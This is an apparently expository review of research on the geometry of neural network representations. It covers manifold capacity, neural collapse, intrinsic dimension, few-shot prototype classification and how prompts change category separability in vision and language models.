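Here † denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is not zero. The symbol tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. NC1 is zero when the activation vectors within each category are all identical. Like the participation ratio, it depends on all the activation vectors.

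Collapse on training examples does not guarantee good performance on new ones, since a network can also form compact groups when trained on false labels. The evidence on new categories is mixed. Tomer Galanti and colleagues found in 2022 that collapse can extend to new categories if the network has trained on enough categories and examples, according to Chou and colleagues in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures*. But a 2023 study found that more diverse features help when the data change.

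### Predicting failure on new categories

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures* tests whether the geometry of familiar categories predicts performance on unfamiliar ones. Chou and colleagues trained networks of several architectures on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and other settings. All the networks had similar accuracy, above 99% on training images and between 88% and 95% on test images. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its activation vectors to recognise other categories, such as those of CIFAR-100.

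Networks with a higher effective dimension and effective utility on CIFAR-10 did better on the new categories, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak and inconsistent predictor. Chou and colleagues suggest that a network with very compact categories has kept too few features beyond those it needs for the original task. A high dimension is a good sign only among well-trained networks, because untrained ones also have high-dimensional categories. The result does not extend to noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the original categories, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

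They next tried the method on 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with an older set of trained weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. For each architecture, they predicted that the version with higher effective dimension and utility on ImageNet would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction if the difference was within the estimated error.

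The predictions were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was correct in 37% of them. In one of the smaller networks, RegNet_Y 400MF, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.1% to 75.8%, but effective dimension fell from 11.0 to 9.2 and accuracy on cars fell from 43.0% to 33.5%. The method failed for the largest vision transformer, where the newer weights did at least as well on eight of the nine datasets despite their lower dimension.

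The comparison with ImageNet accuracy makes the method look stronger than it is. The 126 comparisons cover 14 architectures, and the geometry favoured the older weights for 13 of those architectures. Always choosing the older weights would have been correct in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The other seven correct predictions all come from one architecture, Wide ResNet-50. The comparisons are also not independent, because each pair of networks contributes nine.

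Some evidence suggests that the method can identify when the choice of weights matters. The 37% figure matches 67 correct choices out of 180, which would cover all 20 architectures. If so, the newer weights won exactly half of the comparisons (27 of 54) for the six architectures without a prediction. Other measures, including NC1 and the participation ratio, scored between 62% and 76% alone or in pairs, so the result does not depend on the anchor-point theory.

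### Training for capacity

In 2023 Thomas Yerxa and colleagues introduced maximum manifold capacity representations, a method that trains networks to increase capacity without category labels. Each manifold consists of altered copies of one photograph, such as different crops or versions with changed colours. Calculating capacity at every training step would be slow, so the method uses a simpler quantity. It scales every activation vector to length 1, averages the vectors for each photograph's copies to get a centre, and places the centres in the rows of a matrix. Training then maximises the sum of the matrix's singular values, its nuclear norm.

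With two photographs, if all copies of each coincide and the two centres are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and their sum is 2. If the two centres coincide instead, the singular values are √2 and 0, and their sum is 1.41. If the centres are perpendicular but the copies are spread out enough to shorten each average to length ½, the sum is 1. The nuclear norm is therefore larger when the manifolds are compact and their centres are uncorrelated. Because each manifold comes from one photograph, the method does not directly push different dogs towards the same point, whereas in neural collapse they do converge.

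The method performed about as well as the leading alternatives for learning from unlabelled images. In 2024 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that its objective, like those of the alternatives, rewards giving copies of one image similar activation vectors and spreading the vectors of different images evenly over the sphere. The method's success is therefore not specific evidence for manifold capacity theory.

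Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted, and confirmed in experiments, that the training objective is furthest from its optimum when the number of images in a batch equals the number of dimensions. Evenly spread random vectors have very unequal singular values in that case, and their nuclear norm is only about 85% of the maximum. The norm approaches the maximum when there are many more or many fewer images than dimensions.

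## Do word and grammar categories become separable across a transformer's layers?

Deep Speech 2 learned word manifolds that were easier to separate even though it trained without word labels. Text models also train without grammar labels, which raises the question of whether nouns, verbs and other linguistic categories become easier to separate too. Mamou and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, were the first to measure manifold capacity in transformers. They found that with depth, most categories become easier to separate when the model has to guess a hidden word, but harder to separate when the word is visible.

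### Models and categories

The study covered BERT, three of its variants (RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT) and OpenAI's first GPT. All five models have activation vectors with 768 entries. DistilBERT has six layers, and the others have 12. During training, a special mask token replaces some of the words in BERT's input, and BERT predicts them from the context on both sides. GPT predicts each token from the ones before it.

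In these models, a word has a different activation vector in every sentence. Older static embeddings, such as word2vec, give each word one fixed vector, so a word's manifold would be a single point.

| Kind of category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 80 | "the", "company", "billion" |
| Parts of speech | 33 | determiner, proper noun |
| Semantic tags | 61 | concept, implication |
| Named entities | 18 types, with separate tags for first and later words | person, organisation, date |
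| Dependency depth | 22 | steps from a word to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree |

Mamou and colleagues sampled 50 words per category, except for the four deepest dependency levels, which had between 4 and 12 each. With shuffled labels, capacity was close to the baseline of 0.04 for 50 unrelated points. They used the same mean-field method as the speech study. In BERT, the method's estimates closely matched simulated capacity in a check with 20 samples per category.

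### Masked and visible tokens

Mamou and colleagues grouped the activation vectors at masked tokens by the category of the masked word. Capacity rose through the layers by similar proportions for words, parts of speech, semantic tags and named entities. Manifold radius, manifold dimension and centre correlation all fell, as in vision and speech networks. In an untrained BERT, capacity at masked tokens fell with depth, so the rise comes from training.

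For visible tokens, they grouped the vectors by the category of the word itself. Word capacity was highest in the embedding layer, before any processing, and then fell by about 0.6. Capacity fell by only 0.06 for semantic tags and hardly changed for named entities. Overall, capacity was still higher for visible tokens than for masked tokens.

BERT's prediction task explains both trends. Every masked position starts with the same mask vector plus information about its position, so the first vectors contain almost no information about the missing word. By the last layer, BERT has to score every word in its vocabulary as a candidate, so the vectors for different missing words have to move apart. Grammatical categories separate too, because in a context where "dog" fits, the missing word is usually a noun.

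A visible word, by contrast, starts with a small manifold, because its embedding already identifies it and its samples differ only in position. Each layer then adds information from the surrounding words, which spreads the samples out. BERT uses this information mainly to predict masked words elsewhere in the sentence, and GPT uses it to predict the next token. Training on either task does little to keep the visible word's manifold compact.

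Context spreads out the words in each grammatical category, but it also provides information about their grammatical role. This is why capacity falls less for grammatical categories than for words.

### Ambiguous words

To isolate the second effect, Mamou and colleagues chose 25 words that each occur as at least three parts of speech, so the model has to use context to determine which one applies. "Back", for example, can be a noun, adjective, adverb or particle. For these words, the capacity of part-of-speech manifolds rose across BERT's layers even though the words were visible, and peaked in the middle layers. Capacity fell for a random sample of words.

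The number of words in a category affects its separability for the same reason. Closed classes such as determiners contain few distinct words, so they start out well separated and become more tangled across the layers, much as single words do. Open classes such as nouns contain many words and start out tangled, and their separability changes little.

These results also help explain an apparent conflict with findings from linear probes. Capacity at visible tokens falls with depth, but in 2019 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that part-of-speech probes become more accurate in deeper layers. Mamou and colleagues also saw accuracy rise when they trained probes on 80% of the data, but it fell with depth when they trained on only 10%. They suggest that the different uses of each word separate while the vectors as a whole become more tangled. A probe also needs only one good direction, whereas capacity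 depends on how many good directions there are.

### Dependency depth

At masked tokens, dependency depth was the only category whose capacity generally fell through the layers. At visible tokens, its capacity stayed about the same. Mamou and colleagues point out that depths are ordered numbers, so a test based on random labels may not suit them. A network could represent depth accurately by placing its values in order along a straight line, like the numbers 1 to 9, even though no hyperplane would separate the middle values from the rest. Low capacity therefore does not show that the model lacks information about depth.

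### Fine-tuning on parts of speech

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower task, reversed the trend at visible tokens. Mamou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and measured the capacity of the part-of-speech manifolds as training progressed. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Training step | F1 score | Capacity | Capacity relative to the embedding layer |
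|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.090 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.092 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.100 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.136 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.236 | 1.63 |

The correlation between capacity and F1 is 0.93, but it is calculated from only five points in one training run. In the first ten steps, F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.34 while capacity rose by only about a tenth. Most of this early improvement in F1 probably came from the new readout, which starts untrained, and the larger changes in geometry came later.

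At visible tokens, fine-tuning also raised the capacity of the other kinds of category. At masked tokens, which never appeared during fine-tuning, it had little effect on parts of speech and made words and named entities harder to separate.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these measurements on current language models. Researchers have measured manifold capacity in newer models, but with different categories. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) groups vectors by the answer categories of a classification task, and *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two classes at a time, such as true and false. The capacities they report are not comparable with those for 33 parts of speech.

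*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. Its probes for each part of speech perform about equally well at every layer, with a slight dip in the last few. This shows that the information remains available, but capacity could still rise or fall considerably, as it did in BERT, where probe accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

The contrast between masked and visible tokens should carry over to models that predict the next token, although they have no mask. Each vector belongs to a visible word, and the model also uses it to predict the next word. Grouping the vectors by current word corresponds to the visible case, and grouping them by next word corresponds to the masked case. Based on the 2020 results, we would expect the current-word groups to become harder to separate with depth and the next-word groups to become easier to separate.

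### Intrinsic dimension across layers

Most geometric work on larger models has instead measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a point's position locally within a cloud of points. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, no matter how many directions it bends through.

TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If nearby points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than m times as far away as the first is m^(−d). For example, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for half of all points in one dimension, but for only about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions. TwoNN finds the d that best fits the observed ratios.

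Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a related estimator to five models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They took 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed corpus, and recorded the last token's vector at each layer. The vectors have 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen back by layer 20 of 32. In the fifth, OPT, it peaked later, at about layers 17 to 23.

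The peak was absent in untrained models, and intrinsic dimension stayed low in all layers when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the input. Sequences that were close neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the input layer, which suggests that the model had replaced superficial similarities with more abstract ones. Probes for syntax and meaning also began to work fairly well at roughly the same depth as the peak. The researchers concluded that the model first completes an abstract linguistic description of its input there. In a comparison of only a few models, those with an earlier peak were also better at predicting text.

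Later work supports parts of this interpretation. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found the peak in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them new. They also compared pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical structure:

- Sentences with nested clauses ("the blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting…") had a higher intrinsic dimension than the same clauses joined by "and". The difference usually appeared at or just before the peak and then persisted.
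- "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people than "the politicians advised the potters that were waiting". It had the higher dimension before the peak, but the difference then vanished and, in four models, reversed.
- Sentences with an ambiguous clause tended to have a higher dimension than unambiguous ones, but the difference was small.

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng and Vaidya (2026) report that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension better predict brain responses to language. Fine-tuning models to predict these responses also raised the models' intrinsic dimension and the amount of information about meaning in their vectors.

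Smaller models show a similar rise and fall in intrinsic dimension. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, with an intrinsic dimension of 1% to 3% of the number of components in the vector. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a middle-layer peak in several open-weight models.

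A different choice of inputs can reverse the pattern. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers, roughly where probes for abstract rules become more accurate. Its vectors come from successive steps of generated solutions to school mathematics problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues used unrelated pieces of text. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model, and a high value is not a general sign of abstraction.

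### Why the two kinds of dimension differ

Intrinsic dimension does not depend on category labels, so shuffling the part-of-speech labels among a layer's activation vectors leaves it unchanged, whereas manifold capacity falls to the baseline. A middle-layer peak in intrinsic dimension therefore cannot show whether nouns are becoming easier to separate from verbs. The vectors of all sentences taken together can vary in more ways while each category becomes more compact, as happened with words in the speech networks.

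The two measures would differ even for a single category, because intrinsic dimension describes a small neighbourhood, while manifold dimension depends on the anchor points, which can lie far apart on the convex hull.

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) also measured how many linear dimensions the vectors occupy, by counting the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance. This number was in the thousands for the larger models and grew in proportion to the number of entries in each vector, while intrinsic dimension stayed around ten.

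They also generated sentences from 12 lists of 50 words, first choosing each word independently and then choosing words in fixed groups of two, three or four, which left fewer independent choices. In trained models, the intrinsic dimension of coherent sentences reflected the number of independent choices. The linear dimension instead tracked the variety of word combinations, even when shuffling had made the sentences meaningless.

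### Neural collapse in next-token prediction

Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token in the vocabulary. If language models reached neural collapse, all contexts followed by "dog" would have the same final activation vector, and the vectors for different tokens would form a regular simplex. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) tested how closely small models approach this state by training 230 of them, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories with 29,233 distinct tokens.

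The simplex was impossible because it can have at most d + 1 corners in d dimensions, and even the widest models had vectors of only 1,024 entries. Token frequencies are also very unequal, and one context can have several possible continuations. For example, more than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of them.

Larger models and longer training brought some of the properties closer:

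- The spread within each token's class fell relative to the distances between class centres.
- The centres became more evenly distributed over a sphere. Their average cosine also fell, but the cosines became more unequal, so the centres were not approaching a simplex.
- The readout weights for a token did not align with its class centre, as they do in full collapse.
- The model's prediction more often matched the token with the nearest class centre.

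The first result is weaker than it looks because its measure depends on the length of the activation vectors. Wu and Papyan divided the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class centres, instead of the square, so doubling every activation vector cuts the measure to a quarter without changing the geometry. Class centres did become longer in wider models. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, reports that the same measure produced a false trend in an earlier version of that work. Agreement with the nearest centre is unaffected by this scaling. It also correlated with better predictions (R² = 0.49) among 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of their training data.

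Larger pretrained models are still far from collapse. Abrahao analysed 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance in the next-to-last layer was among contexts with the same next token. Only 4% to 12% was between ten broad groups of tokens, which partly matched parts of speech. In the exception, GPT-2 XL, 69% of the variance was among contexts with the same next token. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

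Categories can be separable even when a large share of the variance lies within them. Suppose two categories have centres at distance 1 on either side of a boundary, and 90% of the total variance lies within the categories, spread evenly over 1,000 directions. The standard deviation in each direction is then about 0.095, so each centre is more than ten standard deviations from the boundary.

The spread within tokens is also necessary for prediction. "She" may be highly probable after "Mary said that", while "he" and "she" may be equally likely after "the doctor said that". Both contexts sometimes precede "she", but they need different activation vectors to produce different probabilities, so the class for "she" cannot collapse to a point.

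Abrahao proved a related lower bound for a category of two tokens. Let q be the average probability of the first token when one of the two comes next, and let I be the information that the context provides about which one it is. If the readout weights of the two tokens differ by a vector of length at most R, the variance D of the activation vectors in the category satisfies

D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I/R²

A category such as "he or she" therefore cannot collapse to a single point if the choice between the words depends on context. The bound would still allow each word to collapse to its own point, since two separate points have some variance. The bound is also loose. In 286 pairs of tokens, the variance of the difference between the two tokens' scores was typically 21 times the minimum. Abrahao conjectures a similar bound for larger categories.

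Broad categories can also form early in training and then weaken. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences with labels such as "red circle" and "red square". The labels did not mark these two as related, yet inputs that shared a colour or shape first developed similar vectors. With enough training and a large enough model, this similarity faded and the labels moved towards equal distances from one another, as neural collapse predicts.

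Real language models follow this course except at the end. In the Pythia models, the share of variance that lies between Abrahao's broad groups peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to 5% to 7% by the middle of training. It then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes.

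## How many examples does it take to read out a new concept?

Manifold capacity assumes fully known categories, but a learner who meets a new concept has only a few examples of it. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) calculated how often such a learner misclassifies new inputs. They kept the network's activation vectors fixed and derived the error of a simple classifier from the geometry of two category manifolds and the number of examples, m.

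### Nearest-average classification

The classifier averages the m activation vectors for each concept and assigns a new input to the concept with the nearer average. Psychologists call this average a prototype. The points equally far from two averages form a hyperplane, so a single linear unit can apply the rule. The unit's weight vector is the difference between the averages, and its bias puts the boundary halfway between them.

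Suppose that the test point belongs to category a. Subtract its squared distance to a's average from its squared distance to b's average, and call half of the result h. The classifier is right when h is positive. The value of h varies with the test point and the examples, but if the manifolds have many dimensions, it is a sum of many small contributions and therefore roughly Gaussian. The error on category a is then

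ε_a = H(SNR_a)

where the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR_a, is the mean of h divided by its standard deviation, and H is the Gaussian tail probability from Gardner's calculation. An SNR of 0 gives an error of 50%, an SNR of 1 gives 16%, and an SNR of 2 gives 2.3%. The main terms are

SNR_a = ½ [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(mD_a) + O_a + O_b/m)

Here R_a² is the mean squared distance of category a's points from their centre, and R_b² is the same for category b.

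The signal, S, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a². Moving the centres apart or shrinking the category raises it.

The term R_b²/R_a² − 1 is a bias that arises when the categories differ in size. An average of m examples misses the true centre by a squared distance of about R²/m, so the larger category has the less accurate average. Its test points therefore tend to lie further from that average, and the classifier assigns too many of them to the smaller category.

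The average of the m examples deviates from the category's centre, which causes errors when a test point deviates in the opposite direction. In many dimensions, two random deviations are nearly perpendicular, so this rarely matters. The resulting noise is 1/(mD_a), where D_a is the participation ratio of category a, a measure of its dimension. This noise falls as either the dimension or the number of examples grows.

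O_a and O_b measure how much each category varies along the line between the centres. Each is S times the category's variance along that line, divided by R_a². The noise from O_b shrinks as the averages become more accurate, but the noise from O_a does not, because it comes from the test points.

The full expression has three more terms. In *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, Kishida reviews the derivation and explains when we can ignore these terms. Two come from random variation in the size of the averages' deviations and shrink as 1/m². The third comes from directions of variation that the two categories share, and it is small if the manifolds are randomly oriented in a space with many more dimensions than the manifolds themselves.

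### One example and five examples

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on artificial manifolds. In their standard case, each category varies equally in 50 directions, its points lie at distance 2 from their centre, and the centres are 1 apart. The signal is therefore 1/4, and there is no bias or overlap.

With one example, the noise is √(1/50), or about 0.141. The SNR is 0.125/0.141 = 0.88, so the error is 19%. With five examples, the noise falls to √(1/250), or about 0.063, the SNR rises to 1.98, and the error is 2.4%. Including the smaller terms raises the five-example error to about 3.3%.

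Changing one property at a time shows its effect according to the main formula:

| Change from the standard case | Error, m = 1 | Error, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 2.4% |
| Centres 20% further apart | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10 directions instead of 50, same radius | 35% | 19% |
| R_b² 20% smaller than R_a² | 43% | 4.8% |
| Centres lie along one of the 50 directions | 24% | 11% |

When there is no bias or overlap, dimension and the number of examples matter only through their product, so five examples in 10 dimensions have the same effect as one example in 50 dimensions. Kishida's text has the ratio m/D instead, but his formula contains the product.

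The small difference in radius makes the errors very unequal. With one example, the classifier gets 43% of the larger category wrong but only 2.3% of the smaller one.

In the last row, extra examples soon stop helping. Kishida calculates that the dimension term and the overlap O_a are equal at four examples. Even with unlimited examples, the error is 3.9%. The SNR then equals half the distance between the centres divided by category a's standard deviation along the line between them. (Sorscher and colleagues' printed expression for this limit squares the overlap term, which does not follow from their main formula.) The nearest-average rule cannot tilt the boundary to avoid this variation, though a classifier that uses the categories' shapes could.

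### New categories of photographs

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on real categories using a ResNet50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. They chose 1,000 categories outside its training set, such as "coati" and "numbat", and used the vectors from its last hidden layer to tell apart the two categories in every pair.

With five examples of each new concept, average accuracy was 98.6%, slightly below the accuracy on categories the network had trained on. With one example it was 92.0%. The same rule reached about 66% when applied to pixels and 56% with an untrained network. The errors the formula predicted from the measured geometry closely matched the actual errors, even though real manifolds are not ellipsoids.

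The match included the effect of unequal sizes. When the classifier had to tell two flowers apart, prairie gentian and plumbago, it correctly identified 87% of the prairie gentian photographs but only 44% of the plumbago photographs, which is worse than guessing.

The maximum-margin hyperplane did about as well as the nearest-average rule up to roughly eight examples, and better beyond that. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every example and copies the label of the closest one. The number of examples it needs to overtake the nearest-average rule grows exponentially with the dimension D. Sorscher and colleagues fitted this crossover as e^(D/10), which is about 7 examples at D = 20 and about 150 at D = 50.

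Prototypes can also be made from category names, without photographs. Sorscher and colleagues took word vectors for the names of the 1,000 familiar categories and found the rotation, scaling and shift that best aligned them with the categories' centres in ResNet50. They then applied the same transformation to the names of new categories to get their prototypes. Accuracy was 93.4%, slightly higher than with one photograph. The prototypes from names were further from the true centres, but the categories varied less along the directions between those prototypes.

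### Unseen visual rules

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, applied the theory to abstract rules, such as "all three panels contain the same shape". They trained four kinds of network on rows of images that followed 35 rules and tested them on five unseen rules. A trial was correct if the network's activation vector for a sample row was closer to the vector for another row with the same rule than to the vector for a row with a different rule. This is equivalent to the one-example case, with the sample as the test point.

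The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones in all four networks, and differences in signal explained most of the variation in error between types of rule. The most accurate network, the Scattering Compositional Learner, had an average error of 26.8% on a set of trials, compared with 27.0% for people.

### Recordings from monkeys

Sorscher and colleagues also applied the classifier to existing recordings from macaques viewing images of 64 computer-generated objects in random positions and orientations on natural backgrounds. The recordings came from 168 sites in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and 88 sites in V4, an earlier stage.

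With five examples, accuracy was 84% in IT, 69% in V4, and barely above chance in a simulation of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. On the same images, AlexNet reached 80% and ResNet50 reached 93%. The theory again predicted the errors for individual pairs of objects. A computer did the classification, so these results show that a simple readout can learn quickly from IT activity, but not that monkeys learn this way.

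The smaller number of V4 sites explains little of the difference. Recording from M neurons instead of the whole population divides the SNR by √(1 + D/M), where D is the manifold's dimension in the whole population. Sorscher and colleagues estimated D at about 12 in IT and found that it was lower in V4. With 88 sites, the loss of SNR in V4 is therefore at most about 7%. The same formula suggests that a downstream neuron with about 200 inputs could learn almost as well as one connected to all of IT.

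Networks and monkeys reach similar accuracy through different geometry. Manifold dimension rises in the networks' early layers and falls in the late ones, whereas in the monkeys it falls from the simulated V1 to V4 and then rises in IT. V4 has a stronger signal than the corresponding network layers, which compensates for its low dimension.

### Why dimension helps here but lowers capacity

Higher dimension reduces few-shot error, yet in capacity theory it makes categories harder to separate. Both effects can occur in the same manifolds. Take balls whose centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, with all points on the surface, and ignore any overlap:

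| Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Error with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.12 | 21% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.025 | 3.9% |
| 4.5 | 50 | 0.021 | 36% |

From the first row to the second, the number of categories that a hyperplane in 1,000 dimensions can separate drops from 120 to about 25, but the error on a pair of new categories falls by more than four fifths.

The difference arises partly because capacity depends on the point of each ball closest to the boundary, while few-shot error is an average over test points. In a 50-dimensional ball, the extreme point in any direction is about seven times as far from the centre along that direction as a typical point. Increasing the dimension at a fixed radius leaves the extreme point where it was but moves typical points closer to the centre along any given direction.

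The two theories also assume that the classifier has different information. Capacity theory allows the best possible hyperplane, and when the manifolds vary along more dimensions, fewer directions avoid that variation. The nearest-average rule uses only m examples, and high dimension makes the errors in its averages less harmful. This benefit disappears as m grows, because the averages become accurate in any dimension.

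The benefit also depends on holding the radius fixed. Without bias or overlap, we can write the SNR as

SNR = ½√m · d²/√(Σvᵢ²)

where d is the distance between the centres and vᵢ is the variance along each axis. Spreading the same total variance over more axes lowers the sum of squares and raises the SNR. Adding new axes of variation while the old ones stay the same does the opposite. The third row of the table has the same variance per axis as the first but five times as many axes, so both the capacity and the few-shot accuracy are worse.

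The capacity of small balls depends on R√D, but their few-shot SNR is √(mD)/R², so Kishida's suggestion that R√D controls both is right only for capacity. A smaller radius increases both capacity and SNR, while a higher dimension lowers capacity and raises the SNR.

Finally, the few-shot theory measures dimension by the participation ratio instead of the anchor points. The participation ratio can be far larger than the anchor-point dimension, as in the small polytope with corners along 100 axes. A category can therefore have a high participation ratio, which helps few-shot learning, without having nearly as high an anchor-point dimension, which would lower capacity.

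In trained networks, dimension and signal often change at the same time. Sorscher and colleagues found that few-shot error fell through the layers of image networks, at first because dimension rose and overlap fell. In the last few layers, dimension dropped again, but the signal rose sharply enough to keep reducing the error. Shang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in the Scattering Compositional Learner, where training strengthened the signal for unseen rules but lowered their dimension. They attribute this to the network compressing all rules, including unseen ones, into the few directions that distinguish the training rules. The other three networks gained both signal and dimension yet made more errors than the Scattering Compositional Learner, so the network with higher dimension is not always the better one.

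### Concepts in language models

*Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky, 2024) extended the theory from images to text. The researchers studied few-shot classification of concept categories using activation vectors from various layers of Llama-3-8B. They confirmed that the approach also applies to text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns text into a single vector. They report geometric properties, and changes across layers, that are unique to language models. Since they worked mainly with one model, this claim needs testing on others.

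Any such comparison can depend on whether a component shared by all the activation vectors has been subtracted. Subtracting it can change the capacity measured in one theory, but it doesn't affect the nearest-average rule in the other, which depends only on distances between points.

Other work shows that class averages are informative in language models, though these averages often use many examples. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) classified 1,112 concepts into 18 categories, such as animals, tools and furniture, by the nearest category centre, with about 90% accuracy. Each centre was an average over about 60 other concepts, so this result is weak evidence about learning from one or five examples. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that the vectors for a similar collection of concepts formed clear clusters for categories such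 as animals and food.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the few-shot case in *The Confidence Manifold*, a study of whether nine language models represent a statement as correct or incorrect. They projected the activation vectors onto a few dimensions and scored each statement by its distance from the two class centres. This worked as well as a trained probe, with an AUC of 0.90, meaning a random correct statement outscored a random incorrect one 90% of the time. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave 89% of the accuracy reached with the full data.

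Cho and colleagues found that the useful signal occupied only three to eight dimensions and that adding more made performance worse. This is consistent with the few-shot theory, because dimensions that do not move the class centres apart add only variance, which lowers the SNR.

In all these studies, researchers calculated the averages outside the model. A language model can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt. *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found that a nearest-average rule predicted the models' answers better than five other learning rules did.

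## How do prompts and reasoning steps change which concepts are separable?

A language model's activation vectors for a sentence depend on the text before it, so the same sentences can form compact category manifolds after one prompt and tangled ones after another. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues found that a prompt can make categories easier to separate while the model's answers remain poor. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung measured capacity at successive points in a written solution and found that each intermediate result became easy to separate just before the model wrote it, then hard to separate again.

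### Instructions and examples

Kirsanov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences with a known sentiment, topic and intent, using five categories for each. For example, a nervous sentence about blood test results belongs to "fear", "health" and "literal". They tested 500 sentences, 100 per category, and drew the prompt examples from another 500.

The main model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. It received each test sentence either alone, after an instruction listing the five categories, or after 1 to 40 labelled examples. Every prompt ended with "Category:". The researchers measured capacity for the last token's vector, from which the model predicts its answer, and for the average of the test sentence's token vectors.

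| Prompt | Capacity at the last token | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Higher than for the sentence alone | Better than with five or fewer examples |
| Examples with correct labels | Higher than with the instruction, even with few examples | Better than the instruction with more than five examples |
| Examples with letters as labels | Much lower than with words as labels | Needs more examples to improve |
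| Examples with shuffled labels | Similar to correct labels | Low for both the new and the original labels |

The examples also made the categories easier to separate at the sentence's own tokens, with a peak around layer 12 of 32. The instruction had little effect there. Examples with correct labels, shuffled labels or letters gave similar results at this stage, so the improvement came mainly from the example sentences.

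Both kinds of prompt lowered the categories' participation ratio at the last token. This drop is consistent with the rise in capacity but does not fully explain it, because the participation ratio can differ widely from the anchor-point dimension.

### Representation quality and readout alignment

Kirsanov and colleagues explain how high capacity and low accuracy can occur together by dividing accuracy into two requirements. The category manifolds must be separable (representation quality), and the model's own readout weights must separate them (readout alignment). Capacity measures only representation quality, because it accounts for every possible hyperplane.

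Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, used a similar division to bound a model's accuracy in choosing between two labels, A and B. Let E_A and E_B be the labels' readout weight vectors and h the final activation vector. The model scores A above B when (E_A − E_B)·h is positive, so it can answer correctly only if h is on the correct side of the hyperplane (E_A − E_B)·h = 0. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed that of the hyperplane through the origin that best separates the two labels. It reaches this limit if the two hyperplanes coincide and no other token in the vocabulary outscores both labels.

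The best hyperplane can be much more accurate than the model's choice between the labels. Suppose the centres of two categories lie at +1 and −1 along one axis, and each category has a standard deviation of 0.3 along that axis and 3 along another. The best hyperplane classifies more than 99.9% of points correctly. If E_A − E_B points 60 degrees away from the first axis, towards the second, the model chooses the correct label only 58% of the time.

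Yang and colleagues studied seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 2 70B, a linear probe separated the categories about as well with eight examples in the prompt as with none, although the model's own accuracy differed by about 80 percentage points. With examples, probe accuracy rose in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment with the label weights rose in later layers. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) found that the two increases came in the same order on three datasets.

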